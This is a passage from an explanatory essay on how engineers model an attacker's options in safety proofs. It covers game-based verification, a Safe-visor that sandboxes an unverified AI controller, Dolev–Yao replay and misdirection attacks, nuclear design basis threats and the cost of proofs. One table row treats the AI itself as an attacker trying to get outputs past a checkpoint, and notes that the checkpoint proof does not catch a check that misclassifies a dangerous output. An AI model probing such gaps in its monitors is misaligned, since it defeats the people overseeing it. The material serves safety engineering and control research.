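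The usual method solves the equation on a grid, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system. Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016), in *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, reduce the computation by dropping some of these quantities and treating them as if the attacker could set them at will. They prove that this over-approximates the set of lost states, so it may class some safe states as lost but never the reverse.

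Another approach is to find an argument that covers every state at once, with no grid. For the tank, let h be the level and define

M = h + (3 − q)²/2

for as long as q is at most 3. While the drain opens at full speed, and the pump raises the level at b cm a minute, M changes at the rate

(b − q) − (3 − q) = b − 3.

Since b is never more than 3, M never rises. The level can't be higher than M, so the tank will not overflow if M is no higher than the brim when the drain starts to open. Once q reaches 3, the drain removes water at least as fast as the pump can add it. These results hold however the attacker varies the pump.

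*Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) presents Kaisar, a language for writing such arguments so that a computer can check them. Kaisar is based on differential game logic, a formal system for games that mix continuous physics with discrete decisions, such as when a controller next reads its sensors. The user writes the defender's strategy together with facts like the one about M, and a program checks that the strategy wins against every move the game allows the attacker. Because the proof contains the strategy, engineers can also use the proof as a basis for generating the controller's code.

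Kaisar has been tested on models of cars and ground robots in which the adversary could disturb both the vehicle's motion and the timing of its controller, within set limits. Disturbing the timing can greatly increase the margin a defender needs. If the attacker on the tank could also delay the defender's controller by two minutes, the level would rise another 6 cm, and the defender would need a margin of 10.5 cm instead of 4.5 cm.

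Proofs of this kind can cover unlimited time and use the exact equations, whereas many automatic tools cover a fixed period or simplify the physics. But someone has to devise M, and Bohrer and Platzer acknowledge that proofs in these logics need human insight for all but simple models.

All of these methods assume that the defender knows the true level. The intruder in the previous section's water-treatment example sends false levels to the controllers, so even a correct proof about the drain would not guarantee protection against that attack.

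### Adding chance

Wind, worn parts and sensor noise make many systems partly random, so the defender can't always rule out harm. In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, the players' choices determine only the probabilities of the next state. The defender can look for a strategy that keeps the probability of harm at or below a limit ε whatever the attacker does. This is the combined requirement from the first section, P(H | d, a) ≤ ε for every a in A, where a is now a whole strategy that can respond to events.

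The backward computation works with probabilities in place of "lost" and "not lost". Let Vₙ(x) be the highest probability of harm within n steps that the attacker can force from state x. It is 1 in a forbidden state. For any other state, V₀(x) is 0 and

Vₙ₊₁(x) = min over u, max over w, of the sum over x′ of P(x′ | x, u, w) × Vₙ(x′),

where u is the defender's action, w is the attacker's, and x′ runs over the possible next states.

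Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, use this principle to build a gatekeeper called a Safe-visor. An unverified AI proposes each action. A supervisor estimates the probability that the system will break the safety rule by the end of the period if it takes this action and a trusted fallback controller then takes over. The estimate includes the risk already run since the start. If it is below the limit, the supervisor allows the action. Otherwise the fallback controller acts. The researchers prove that this keeps the probability within the limit whatever strategy the attacker chooses.

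The design was tested on a small drone that had to stay within half a metre of a moving ground vehicle, in each of two directions, for one minute. The vehicle was the adversary and could accelerate at up to 0.6 metres per second squared in each direction, while the drone could accelerate at up to 2.5. To make the calculation finite, the positions and speeds were divided into small cells, and the proof allows for the difference between this approximation and the real drone. The limit on the probability of a violation was 1% for each direction.

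In 100,000 simulated runs with the Safe-visor in place, the drone never broke the rule, even though the unverified controller chose commands at random and the supervisor accepted about 70% of them. Without the Safe-visor, every run failed. But the simulated vehicle also moved at random, because the researchers found it hard to calculate the best attack. The simulation therefore shows that the Safe-visor copes with a bad controller and random disturbances, while the claim that it copes with a clever opponent rests on the proof.

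In a test on a real drone, the supervisor accepted only 2.5% of the commands in one direction and 8% in the other from an AI controller trained by trial and error. The researchers say the AI flew worse on the real drone than in simulation because its training model didn't match the real machine. The Safe-visor kept the drone within bounds when the AI would have let it stray too far, but the fallback controller did nearly all the flying.

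The 1% limit covers one minute. If the drone flew for an hour with a new 1% limit each minute, the chance of a violation in one direction could reach about 45%. The proof also assumes that the defender knows the drone's full state, which a laboratory motion-capture system provided in the experiment. The proof does not cover an attacker who could interfere with that system.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

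The methods for stochastic games assume a known P(x′ | x, u, w), but engineers often know a failure rate only within a range. They can instead give the model a set of probability distributions and plan for the worst one. Statisticians call this use of a set imprecise probability. When the system also changes state as the defender acts, the model is a robust Markov decision process.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that a robust Markov decision process is a game, a connection researchers had noticed by 1973. The defender chooses an action, an imaginary opponent chooses a distribution over next states from the set allowed for that state and action, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. If the opponent must choose before seeing the defender's action, the defender may do better by acting at random, like the guard who divides his nights between the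 control room and the fuel store. Acting at random doesn't help if the opponent sees the action first.

A model of natural failures can cover an attacker. Suppose a relay fails on between one in 1,000 and one in 100 demands, and the defender's plan is safe at every rate in that range. The plan is also safe against a saboteur who can only make the relay less reliable, for example by delaying its maintenance, as long as the failure rate stays within the range. If he can disable the relay, the failure rate becomes 1 and the guarantee no longer applies. The defender would then have to widen the range to include 1 and check whether any plan is still safe.

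The calculation is manageable only if the opponent's choice in each state doesn't limit his choices in the others, a condition Grand-Clément calls rectangularity. Suppose the plant has two such relays, and an accident happens if both fail on the same demand. An opponent who can choose freely makes both fail at the worst rate, so the chance of an accident is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000. If the real saboteur can reach only one relay, the chance is 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000. The rectangular model is still safe to use because it overstates the risk, in this case tenfold.

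Modelling the link between the attacker's choices exactly is much harder. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, even finding the worst case for a given plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every example. The counter in the five-host network avoids this difficulty by recording in the state how many destructive actions the attacker has left. He can then choose freely among the moves open to him in each state, and the limit still holds, but the counter increases the number of states.

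Engineers usually think of an uncertain failure rate as unknown but fixed, whereas an attacker may keep changing it. Another advantage of rectangular sets is that, under some mild technical conditions, an attacker who keeps changing the rate can do no more harm in the long run than one who chooses it once.

Without rectangularity, using the past can matter a great deal. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and in each round the defender predicts whether the system will stay where it is or move. A correct prediction of staying scores 0, a correct prediction of moving scores 1, and a wrong prediction scores −1. The chance that the next state is the first one is unknown but fixed, and it doesn't depend on the current state. A defender who ignores the past loses an average of 1/3 a round in the worst case. One who sees which state the system goes to first, and from then on assumes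 that state is the more likely one, loses an average of at most 1/4 a round in the long run.

An attacker who could change the chance of each state would ruin this second plan. He could send the system to the first state once, wait for the defender to start betting on it, and then send it to the second state every time. The defender would lose every bet from then on, for a loss of 1 per round. Learning from past outcomes is sensible when they are left to chance, but it can be worse than ignoring them when an opponent chooses them.

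The same problem arises when designers derive the set from data. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes an AI that learns a world model and a simulated opponent that disturbs the model's predictions within a set calibrated from data. This is a reasonable way to allow for gusts of wind and ordinary modelling errors, but if the data contain no attacks, the set describes how the system behaves when nobody is trying to break it. To cover an attacker, the designers would have to add the behaviour an attacker could cause.

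## How are an attacker's options written down and limited?

A worst-case proof covers only the moves that the designer has listed for the attacker. Designers make this list by setting limits on what the attacker can do, without assuming anything about the attacker's intentions. Intentions are harder to work out than what an intruder could do with a water plant's pumps. A saboteur, a blackmailer and a bored teenager may all break into the same plant, and the blackmailer may turn to sabotage if nobody pays.

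The limits usually concern access, budget, computation and physics. In the notation of the first section, the set A contains every attack a for which

access(a) is within S, cost(a) ≤ B and work(a) ≤ W,

and whose effects are physically possible. Here S lists the places, machines and accounts the attacker can reach, B is his budget, and W is the amount of computing he can do. For the water tank in the previous section, S contained the pump but not the drain or the sensors, and the pump could raise the level by at most 3 cm a minute. The proof that the tank can't overflow needs these facts about the attacker and no others.

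A defender can enforce some limits but can only forecast others. If the owner installs a small pump, an engineer can measure its top rate, and an attacker cannot make it pump faster. A limit on an intruder's money or on how many machines he will destroy, such as the two-action limit in the five-computer network, is a forecast about a person. Both kinds of limit enter the mathematics in the same way, so anyone reading a safety case has to tell them apart.

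### The attacker who controls the network

The standard attacker model for communication protocols comes from the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who described it in the early 1980s. The attacker controls the whole network, so he can read, block, delay, copy and redirect every message, and send his own in anyone's name. But he can't break encryption, so without the right key he can neither read an encrypted message nor create one.

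Suppose a control centre and a substation share a secret key k. The centre sends the order {open breaker 7}ₖ, where the brackets mean the message is locked with k. The attacker can't read or change the order, but he can record it and open the breaker later by sending it again, for example on the coldest night of the winter.

To stop this, the substation can first send out a fresh random number N and then accept only {N, open breaker 7}ₖ. An old recording contains an old number, so the substation ignores it. To prove that no other trick works, a verifier starts with everything the attacker knows, which is every message sent so far and any keys of his own, and adds whatever he can derive using these rules:

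- He can split a message into its parts, or join parts into a message.
- If he knows a message and a key, he can lock the message with the key.
- If he has a locked message and its key, he can unlock it.

Nobody sends k over the network, so no sequence of these steps gives it to the attacker, and without k he can't make a locked order. He can only get one from the centre, which sends it when an operator decides to open the breaker.

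The protocol is still unsafe if two substations, North and South, share the same key and each has a breaker 7. North sends out its number N, and the attacker forwards it to the centre as if it came from South. When an operator orders South's breaker to open, the centre replies with {N, open breaker 7}ₖ, and the attacker delivers the reply to North. The wrong breaker opens, although nobody has broken any encryption. The designer can fix this by including the substation's name in the locked message. A person trying to think of likely attacks can easily miss this one, but a program that tries every derivation will find it. Ammann notes that researchers have used one such program, Tamarin, to check the design of WireGuard, a common protocol for private network connections.

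Because a Dolev–Yao attacker can block every message, no protocol can guarantee that an order will arrive. The proof shows that the breaker never opens without an order, but it can't show that the breaker opens when ordered. If opening the breaker is the protective action, the substation also needs an on-site relay that can act without the centre.

### Security levels

Factories and utilities often use the four security levels of the IEC 62443 series, to which IEC 61508 leaves most questions of security.

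| Level | The attacker that the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who breaches security casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | One with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | One with sophisticated means, extensive resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and high motivation |

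The owner divides the plant into zones and sets a target level for each. The target can differ across seven groups of requirements, so a control room might need level 3 for checking who is logging in but only level 1 for keeping data confidential.

Each level requires specific measures. For example, only level 3 and above require people who log in from an untrusted network to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 entered the control networks with stolen passwords, and a system built to level 2 might not have stopped them.

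The levels help an owner buy equipment and compare suppliers, but a verifier can't use them as they stand. "Moderate resources" doesn't specify whether the attacker can take over two machines or ten. Motivation is also part of the definition, so a highly motivated attacker with few resources fits none of the levels. And unlike a Safety Integrity Level, a security level doesn't come with a failure rate, so two plants at level 3 may face very different risks.

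### The design basis threat

American nuclear power plants must defend against a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers to expect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had one since 1979. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (2026), describes well-trained, dedicated attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and who know which equipment to destroy. They may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many, with automatic weapons and explosives. An insider may turn off alarms for them or join the fighting. They may also use a vehicle bomb on land or water, or a cyberattack. The description leaves out what the attackers hope to achieve.

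The public text gives no numbers. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that separate documents, open only to people with clearance and a need to know, contain details such as specific weapons. The NRC can update these documents without changing the regulation, as long as the changes stay within its wording. Secrecy helps because attackers who knew how many people a plant could hold off could bring more. But it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the plant's threat model is strict enough.

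The current description dates from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In April 2003, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a stronger threat by adding guards and patrols and checking vehicles farther from the buildings. In 2005, Congress told the NRC to revise the regulation and consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks and help from several insiders. The 2007 rule added attackers in multiple groups and explicitly included a cyber threat for the first time.

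Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for about 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001. The NRC disagreed, pointing out that an official US report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings. It acknowledged that the FBI had counted them as one act by four teams, and said it had set its own number through its own statistical analysis. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, petitioned for shields to protect reactors from a jumbo jet. When it proposed the rule, the NRC thought better airport and airline security was the best protection against such an attack, and the regulation still doesn't list aircraft.

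Terrorists can hijack an aircraft, but the NRC chose the design basis threat to cover only attackers against whom "private security forces should reasonably have to defend". The design basis threat therefore partly reflects how the plant's owner and the government divide the work of defense. That is a sensible way to assign duties, but a plant that withstands the design basis threat is safe only if someone else stops the remaining attacks.

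Plants test their defences in force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers try to reach and disable vital equipment while the guards try to stop them. These exercises can reveal slow responses and blind spots, but if the mock attackers have only the abilities in the design basis threat, the exercises can't reveal that it understates what real attackers can do.

NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June 2026, would keep the design basis threat but change much of the defence. Each guard would take part in a force-on-force exercise every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year. The rule would remove the minimum of ten armed responders. It would also let owners rely on the police for part of the defence or, with the NRC's approval, all of it. As recently as January 2025, NRC (2025) said that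 it had always interpreted its rules to mean that plants could not count on police help.

The proposal also includes a test that resembles a safety game. An owner would look for "achievable target sets", groups of equipment that the design basis attackers could destroy and whose loss would irreversibly release more than a set dose of radiation. If none exist even when the owner ignores guards, alarms and emergency repairs, the defender would win the game without making a move, and the plant would be exempt from most of the physical-security requirements. A reactor that passes this test honestly may be safer than one that depends on alert guards. But the result depends entirely on the threat model. If attackers have a larger bomb than the model allows, the plant may have no guards to stop them.

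The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American campaign group, opposes the proposal. Its nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, argues in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule would accept attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He also says the police have other priorities and too little training to replace a plant's own guards. The NRC replies that plants would still provide "reasonable assurance" of protection, and estimates that the industry would save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Lyman's objections concern how much harm is acceptable and who defends the plant, and a plant could fail in either respect even if its threat model were perfect.

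### Numerical budgets

A verifier needs numerical limits on what the attacker can do. The previous section left open the problem of an intruder who feeds false water levels to a controller. One solution is to install several level sensors and have the controller use the middle reading. If the attacker can corrupt at most f sensors, the owner needs 2f + 1. With three sensors, one of them corrupted, the middle reading stays within the range of the two honest readings, whatever the attacker sends. If he corrupts two, he can choose the middle reading.

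The owner can estimate f, the number of sensors the attacker can corrupt, from the attacker's budget. If corrupting a sensor costs £50,000 and he has £120,000, he can corrupt two. Five sensors are then enough, because he would have to corrupt three to control the middle reading, which would cost £150,000. This estimate holds only if he has to pay for each sensor separately. If all five send their readings through one network device, he needs to corrupt only that device.

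Limits on computation give the defender a much larger margin. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's, whereas two more sensors add only £50,000 to the attacker's costs. The Dolev–Yao model can therefore treat encryption as unbreakable with little loss of realism, as long as the software uses it correctly and nobody steals the key.

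### Bits through wires

Ammann, launching a £20 million ARIA call for verified security software in May 2026, argues that defenders can completely describe one large class of attacks, "pure cyber" attacks, which consist only of sending bits through wires to code running on hardware. The attacker succeeds by finding an input that makes the code do something its designers didn't intend. If the designers specify everything the code may do, and prove that it never does anything else, no such input exists.

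The attacker's options in this class are bounded but numerous. A 1,500-byte network packet has 12,000 bits, so there are 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ possible packets of that size, a number with more than 3,600 digits. No test could try them all, but a proof can cover them because it deals with each branch of the program rather than each packet. A physical intruder's options are harder to specify, because he can dig a tunnel, bribe a guard or do something the designer never considered.

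The table shows how four of the call's example projects describe the attacker and what each proof would leave out.

| Component to verify | What the attacker can do | What the proof assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SSH server, used to log in to remote machines | Send any bytes without logging in | Encryption routines and operating system are correct |
| TLS server, used for secure web connections | Control the whole network connection | Encryption routines and certificate checks are correct; hardware is out of scope |
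| Manager of a private network | Tamper with its traffic, try to add a device, or take over one legitimate device | The encrypted connections work, and the identities supplied to it are genuine |
| Checkpoint for an AI system's outputs | Try to get an output past the checks; the attacker may be the AI itself | Each check makes the right decision |

The last project's proof guarantees only that no output can skip the checks. It still holds if a check wrongly classifies a dangerous output as harmless.

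Ammann excludes four kinds of attack from the claim:

- social engineering, such as phoning a help desk and talking someone into resetting a password;
- misconfiguration, such as the forgotten remote-access link in the five-computer network;
- supply-chain compromise, such as malicious code hidden in a supplier's update;
- physical side channels, such as working out a key from the electricity a chip uses.

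She estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30% to 40% of worldwide losses from cyberattacks, which she puts at several trillion pounds a year. On that estimate, a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. The estimate is rough because the annual reports she cites, from Google Cloud and Verizon, mainly count incidents, and a few incidents can cause most of the losses. She also defines pure cyber attacks as those that don't rely on phishing, social engineering or supply-chain compromise, so her figure may include misconfiguration, which the claim excludes.

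Attackers would also adapt. If verified software stopped attacks that cause 35% of losses, and half of those attackers turned to phishing and did as much damage as before, losses would fall by only 17.5%. Ammann argues that a smaller cyber attack surface would still let defenders concentrate on the other routes and would raise the cost of a successful attack. That seems right, but the benefit is smaller than the full value of the losses those attacks cause.

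Fully describing an attacker's options is also still largely a goal. A compiler bug can turn correct source code into vulnerable machine code, and an attacker can exploit the hardware that runs it. Ammann points out that processor makers typically describe their instructions only in prose, in ambiguous documents hundreds of pages long. Someone has to translate these descriptions into mathematics before a verifier can reason about the chip.

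### A model of what DNA can do

Engineers can in principle obtain a computer's full specification, but living cells have none, so it is much harder to prove that a DNA order is harmless. Ammann has proposed an over-approximation that avoids predicting the course of a disease and checks only whether a virus could enter human cells, which it must do to infect someone. A program could pair each protein that the ordered DNA encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the two could help a virus to enter. The model would need to cover only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair allowed entry, the program would classify the sequence as unable to infect people.

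A virus with ten proteins and a cell surface with 3,000 would give 30,000 pairs, a demanding but finite calculation. The program does not need to predict how ill anyone would become. It would refuse some harmless or useful things, because many of these can also enter cells. Ammann acknowledges that the rule would block some helpful gene therapies, which work by carrying genes into cells, and that a test based on binding alone would flag many useful drugs.

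To recover some of these uses, she suggests developing antibodies that neutralise each suspicious protein. Companies would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody works. Clinics could make the antibodies on demand, and a monitoring network would look for the proteins in the environment. She accepts that current technology can't do this.

Even if every calculation were correct, the rule would cover only one route to harm. A toxin can injure people without any virus entering a cell, and a pathogen can infect crops or livestock. The safety specification of Dalrymple and colleagues, which also covers toxic chemicals, would therefore need further models. The program would also have to check both the order and what a customer could make from it with ordinary laboratory equipment.

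### Is any of this feasible?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

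Biology is even harder to model. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He doubts that biologists could collect enough data about a real body to start simulating it, even if they had the equations. And if someone did prove that a DNA machine was safe, he thinks its buyer would still need continual physical inspections to know that their machine matched the one in the proof.

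*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a broader objection. He argues that a world model just moves the problem, because its designers then have to show that the model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why. He says that requiring proofs of safety from DNA machines amounts to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

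Ammann replies that an over-approximation is enough. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and switch control to a simpler backup if they don't match. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware could tie a proof to a particular machine, though she accepts that the buyer would then have to trust the hardware.

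The first reply answers much of Dickson's case, because a designer who needs to know only whether a virus can enter a cell doesn't have to simulate a body for years. One reader of his article also complained that he had attacked a harder proposal than the actual one, which was to stop machines making certain known pathogens. Dickson's objection remains strong for new pathogens, since nobody has shown that the cell-entry calculation is reliable. The monitor helps against unintentional errors in the model, but an intruder who controls the sensors can send it the readings that the model predicts.

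Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded. He has since complained that advocates cite simple, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful AI to argue that it is important. He wants to see a demonstration. Ammann names power grids, supply chains and critical software as domains that are both important and well enough understood. Software at the edge of a network looks like the best place to settle the disagreement, because its inputs are bounded and intruders do attack it.

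She also concedes that these methods are poorly suited to problems that depend on the actions of individual people, unless there are so many people that their differences average out. This seems to undermine the use of the methods against attackers, because an attacker and the employee he tricks are both individuals.

A worst-case proof doesn't have to predict which move the attacker will choose. The difficulty arises when his moves include persuading someone else. One of Ammann's readers asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A designer can make a crude one by assuming that the attacker can make any employee do anything that employee is able to do, and then limiting how many employees he can control.

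One way to limit an attacker's options is to assume a maximum number of employees he can control. If he can control one, he can't open a valve that requires separate codes from two employees. If he can control two, the plant needs three codes. The nuclear industry similarly assumes that attackers have an inside helper. This approach avoids having to model psychology, but it slows down honest people. An operator working alone at night can't open the valve in an emergency. The number of employees an attacker can control is still a forecast.

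### How limits age

Physical limits last until someone changes the equipment. If a maintenance crew replaces the water plant's pump with one that raises the level by 5 cm a minute, the old proof no longer applies to the plant. Owners can require a new proof before any such change.

Assumed limits on an attacker's skill and money can become outdated even if the plant doesn't change. Ammann reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated high-severity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully secured operating systems. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. For those 27 years, a threat model that assumed nobody would find such a flaw had seemed reasonable. The IEC 62443 levels have the same weakness, because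 as AI tools become cheaper, more attackers with "simple means" will be able to do what used to take a specialist. A plant built for level 2 will then face stronger attackers under the same definition.

The designer can estimate how long a budget will last. If the cost of an attack halves every T months, the defence stays beyond the attacker's budget for

T × log₂(cost of a successful attack today / attacker's budget).

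For the five water sensors, the attack costs £150,000 and the attacker's budget is £120,000. If costs halve every year, the limit lasts about four months. If they halve every four months, it lasts less than six weeks. With nine sensors, the attacker must corrupt five, at £250,000, and under yearly halving the limit lasts about 13 months, so the four extra sensors add about nine months. A 128-bit key lasts far longer. If computers doubled in speed every year, it would take about 43 years for the time needed to try every key to fall from 11 trillion years to roughly one. This assumes that nobody finds a mathematical shortcut, which the formula doesn't account for.

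Nuclear regulators revise their threat model periodically. The NRC says that it has reviewed threats with intelligence and law-enforcement agencies since 1979, but it still had to strengthen the requirements after an attack in 2001 had shown what terrorists could do. People can also disagree about whether an old limit has become too strict or too lenient. Announcing the 2026 proposal, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" and placed unnecessary burdens on owners, while UCS argues that threats at home and from abroad have increased. The numbers that would help to settle the disagreement are secret.

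Where secrecy allows, owners can make revision easier by publishing the point at which a defence fails as well as the fact that it passed. The owner of the water plant could state that five sensors withstand two corrupted ones, and record separately that corrupting one cost about £50,000 on a given date. If the price falls to £20,000, the same £120,000 will corrupt six. The proof for two is still correct, but anyone comparing six with the published limit of two can see that the plant now needs 13 sensors or a different defence.

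## What does it cost to model the attacker's options?

If an attacker can corrupt six water sensors, the plant in the previous section needs 13 instead of five. Assuming a stronger attacker also takes more computing time, because the program has more possible attacks to examine, and people have to specify and prove more. A cautious model also forbids some harmless actions, so customers lose service. Owners can often reduce one of these burdens by accepting more of another. For example, a coarse model of the attacker saves computing time but blocks more useful work.

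### Counting states and combinations

With n hosts, the network game has 5ⁿ × 48 states. For five hosts, Hsain and Almuhammadi needed about five seconds on an ordinary laptop to work out the moves from every state, then almost no time to solve the game. The table shows how the computing time grows with more hosts, assuming the same rules and laptop speed. The times account for each player having more hosts to act on.

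| Hosts | States | Time to work out the moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150,000 | 5 seconds |
| 10 | about 469 million | about 9 hours |
| 20 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | about 19,000 years |

Twenty computers make a small office. Just recording whether each state is lost, at one bit per state, would take about 570 terabytes.

The number of possible attacks on a grid grows more slowly, because the planner only has to choose which components fail. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures, 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. If a computer needs a tenth of a second to simulate each one, it finishes the single failures in under two minutes, the pairs in about 14 hours and the triples in about 192 days. Sets of four would take about 131 years. Planners can divide this work among many computers, and the interdiction programs described earlier avoid most of it by searching for the worst attack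 instead of listing every attack.

### What makes a problem hard

Two models of the same size can differ enormously in difficulty. A problem is easy in theory if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. At the other extreme, a problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case.

| What the model contains | Known difficulty | In practice |
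|---|---|---|
| An opponent, with every move visible and no chance | Time proportional to the number of moves | Only the size of the map matters |
| Chance but no opponent (a Markov decision process) | Polynomial time | Computers solve very large cases |
| Chance and an opponent (a stochastic game) | Nobody has found a polynomial method or proved that none exists | Approximation usually works, but bounding the error takes extra effort |
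| An opponent who can hide his moves, without chance | Exponential time in the worst case | Solvers manage only small models |
| Hidden moves and chance, with no time limit | Undecidable | Solvers restrict the period or approximate |
| A Stackelberg game with many types of attacker | NP-hard | Programs handle moderate numbers of types |
| A communication protocol used a limited number of times | NP-complete | Programs can check a few uses |
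| The same protocol used any number of times | Undecidable | Programs may never finish, or may need a person's help |

Stochastic games suit a gatekeeper better than their place in the table suggests. In the standard versions, the defender has an optimal plan that takes one fixed action in each state. Once someone has found such a plan, only the attacker has choices left, so the game becomes a decision process that a verifier can solve in polynomial time.

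Hidden moves increase the computation much more. A realistic filter for the five-host game could use only what the defender knows. If all five hosts look clean, any combination of them may still be compromised, which gives 32 possibilities. The defender's knowledge is a list of the possibilities he can't rule out, and more than four billion such lists are possible. Most would never come up in play, but the solver has to compute which ones do.

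In Bayesian Stackelberg games, which include several types of attacker, the number of combinations to consider grows exponentially with the number of types. With one type, a computer can take each target in turn and find the best patrol policy that makes it the attacker's best reply. An airport with eight terminals needs eight of these small calculations. With three types, each with its own best reply, there are 8³, or 512, combinations, and with ten types there are more than a billion. Good programs skip most of them, but no known method is fast on every example.

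For protocols, the difficulty is the number of sessions, or separate runs. An attacker can hold many sessions at once and use a message from one in another. A verifier that allows up to three sessions will eventually give a definite answer, but it will miss an attack that needs four. Tamarin, the program used on WireGuard, places no limit on the number of sessions, so it may never finish unless an engineer guides the proof.

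### Cheaper models and what they give up

Abstraction saves computing time by merging states that differ only in details the designer can ignore. Suppose 17 of an office's 20 hosts are identical workstations with identical links. The program can then count how many are in each condition without recording which ones. There are 5,985 ways to divide 17 hosts among five conditions, so with the other three hosts the game has 5³ × 5,985 × 48 states, or about 36 million instead of 4.6 × 10¹⁵.

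If the workstations are interchangeable, this loses nothing. If one of them belongs to the network's administrator, the designer has to keep it separate or assume that all 17 have the administrator's access. The second choice is safe, but the solver may then report that no defence exists when there is one.

Symbolic methods use a formula to describe a set of states. For example, "at least three hosts are running" covers 2,133 of the 3,125 combinations of conditions in the five-host network, and the program can work with that formula instead of a list. The proof that the tank can't overflow used the same idea to cover infinitely many water levels. The saving is unpredictable, because the formula can become as long as the list it replaces if the dangerous states have no simple pattern.

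Looking only a few moves ahead saves time but can miss lost states. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's original network, a one-move check would find 19,238 of the lost states that don't yet break the rule and miss 7,032. Removing the forgotten link to the workstation reduces only the number of states three or four moves from a violation, from 640 to 512, so an owner who looked two moves ahead would conclude that the link made no difference to the safety rule. Four moves are enough to find every lost state in this network, but the owner has to run the full calculation to learn that.

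A fourth way to reduce the modelling work deals with hidden moves. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) studies a drone whose satellite navigation an attacker can distort. When the drone flies north, the attacker can push it north-east or north-west without being noticed, so after one step it could be in any of three places. A human operator can sometimes find its true position by examining the camera feed.

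A model of this must hide the drone's true position from the drone, which standard solvers can't do. Elfar and colleagues therefore changed the order of play. The drone makes all its moves up to the next position check, and then the attacker makes his, one for each of the drone's. The drone can't use information about the attacker's moves because he hasn't made them yet. The researchers prove that the reordered game reaches the same positions with the same probabilities as the original whenever the operator locates the drone.

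The model grows as the drone flies longer between checks. On a map of 64 squares, four steps needed 11,608 states and seven steps needed 876,550, and the time to build the model rose from three seconds to almost four minutes, so the number of steps has to be limited. In the reordered model, the attacker also knows the drone's whole plan before he acts, which makes the strategies conservative. If the attacker could interfere after the first step, no plan with six steps between checks kept the drone clear of the danger zones. With fewer than three position checks, the drone had no guaranteed chance of reaching its target. With three, its chance was between 33.7% and 94.4%, depending on what the attacker did. Elfar and colleagues warn that for some systems this approach can easily leave no workable plan.

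### The labour of proof

Even when a computer can handle a model, people have to write it and, for software, prove that the code matches it. This work was slow in the best-known examples. ARIA, in its 2026 call for verified security software, puts the verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about one and a half lines per working day. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

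AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine AI models formal specifications in three verification languages and asked each model to write programs and prove that they meet their specifications. The models usually had five attempts at each task, and the results were checked with a proof checker.

| Language | Solved by at least one of the nine models | Solved by the best single model |
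|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

No single model achieved the results in the middle column, though people often quote them as if one had. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to automatic solvers, while Lean requires more explicit steps. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, so the results are weak evidence about verifying a whole kernel. They are also a year old, and the models were already improving quickly. On an older set of Dafny programs that needed only proofs, the best single model's score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89%.

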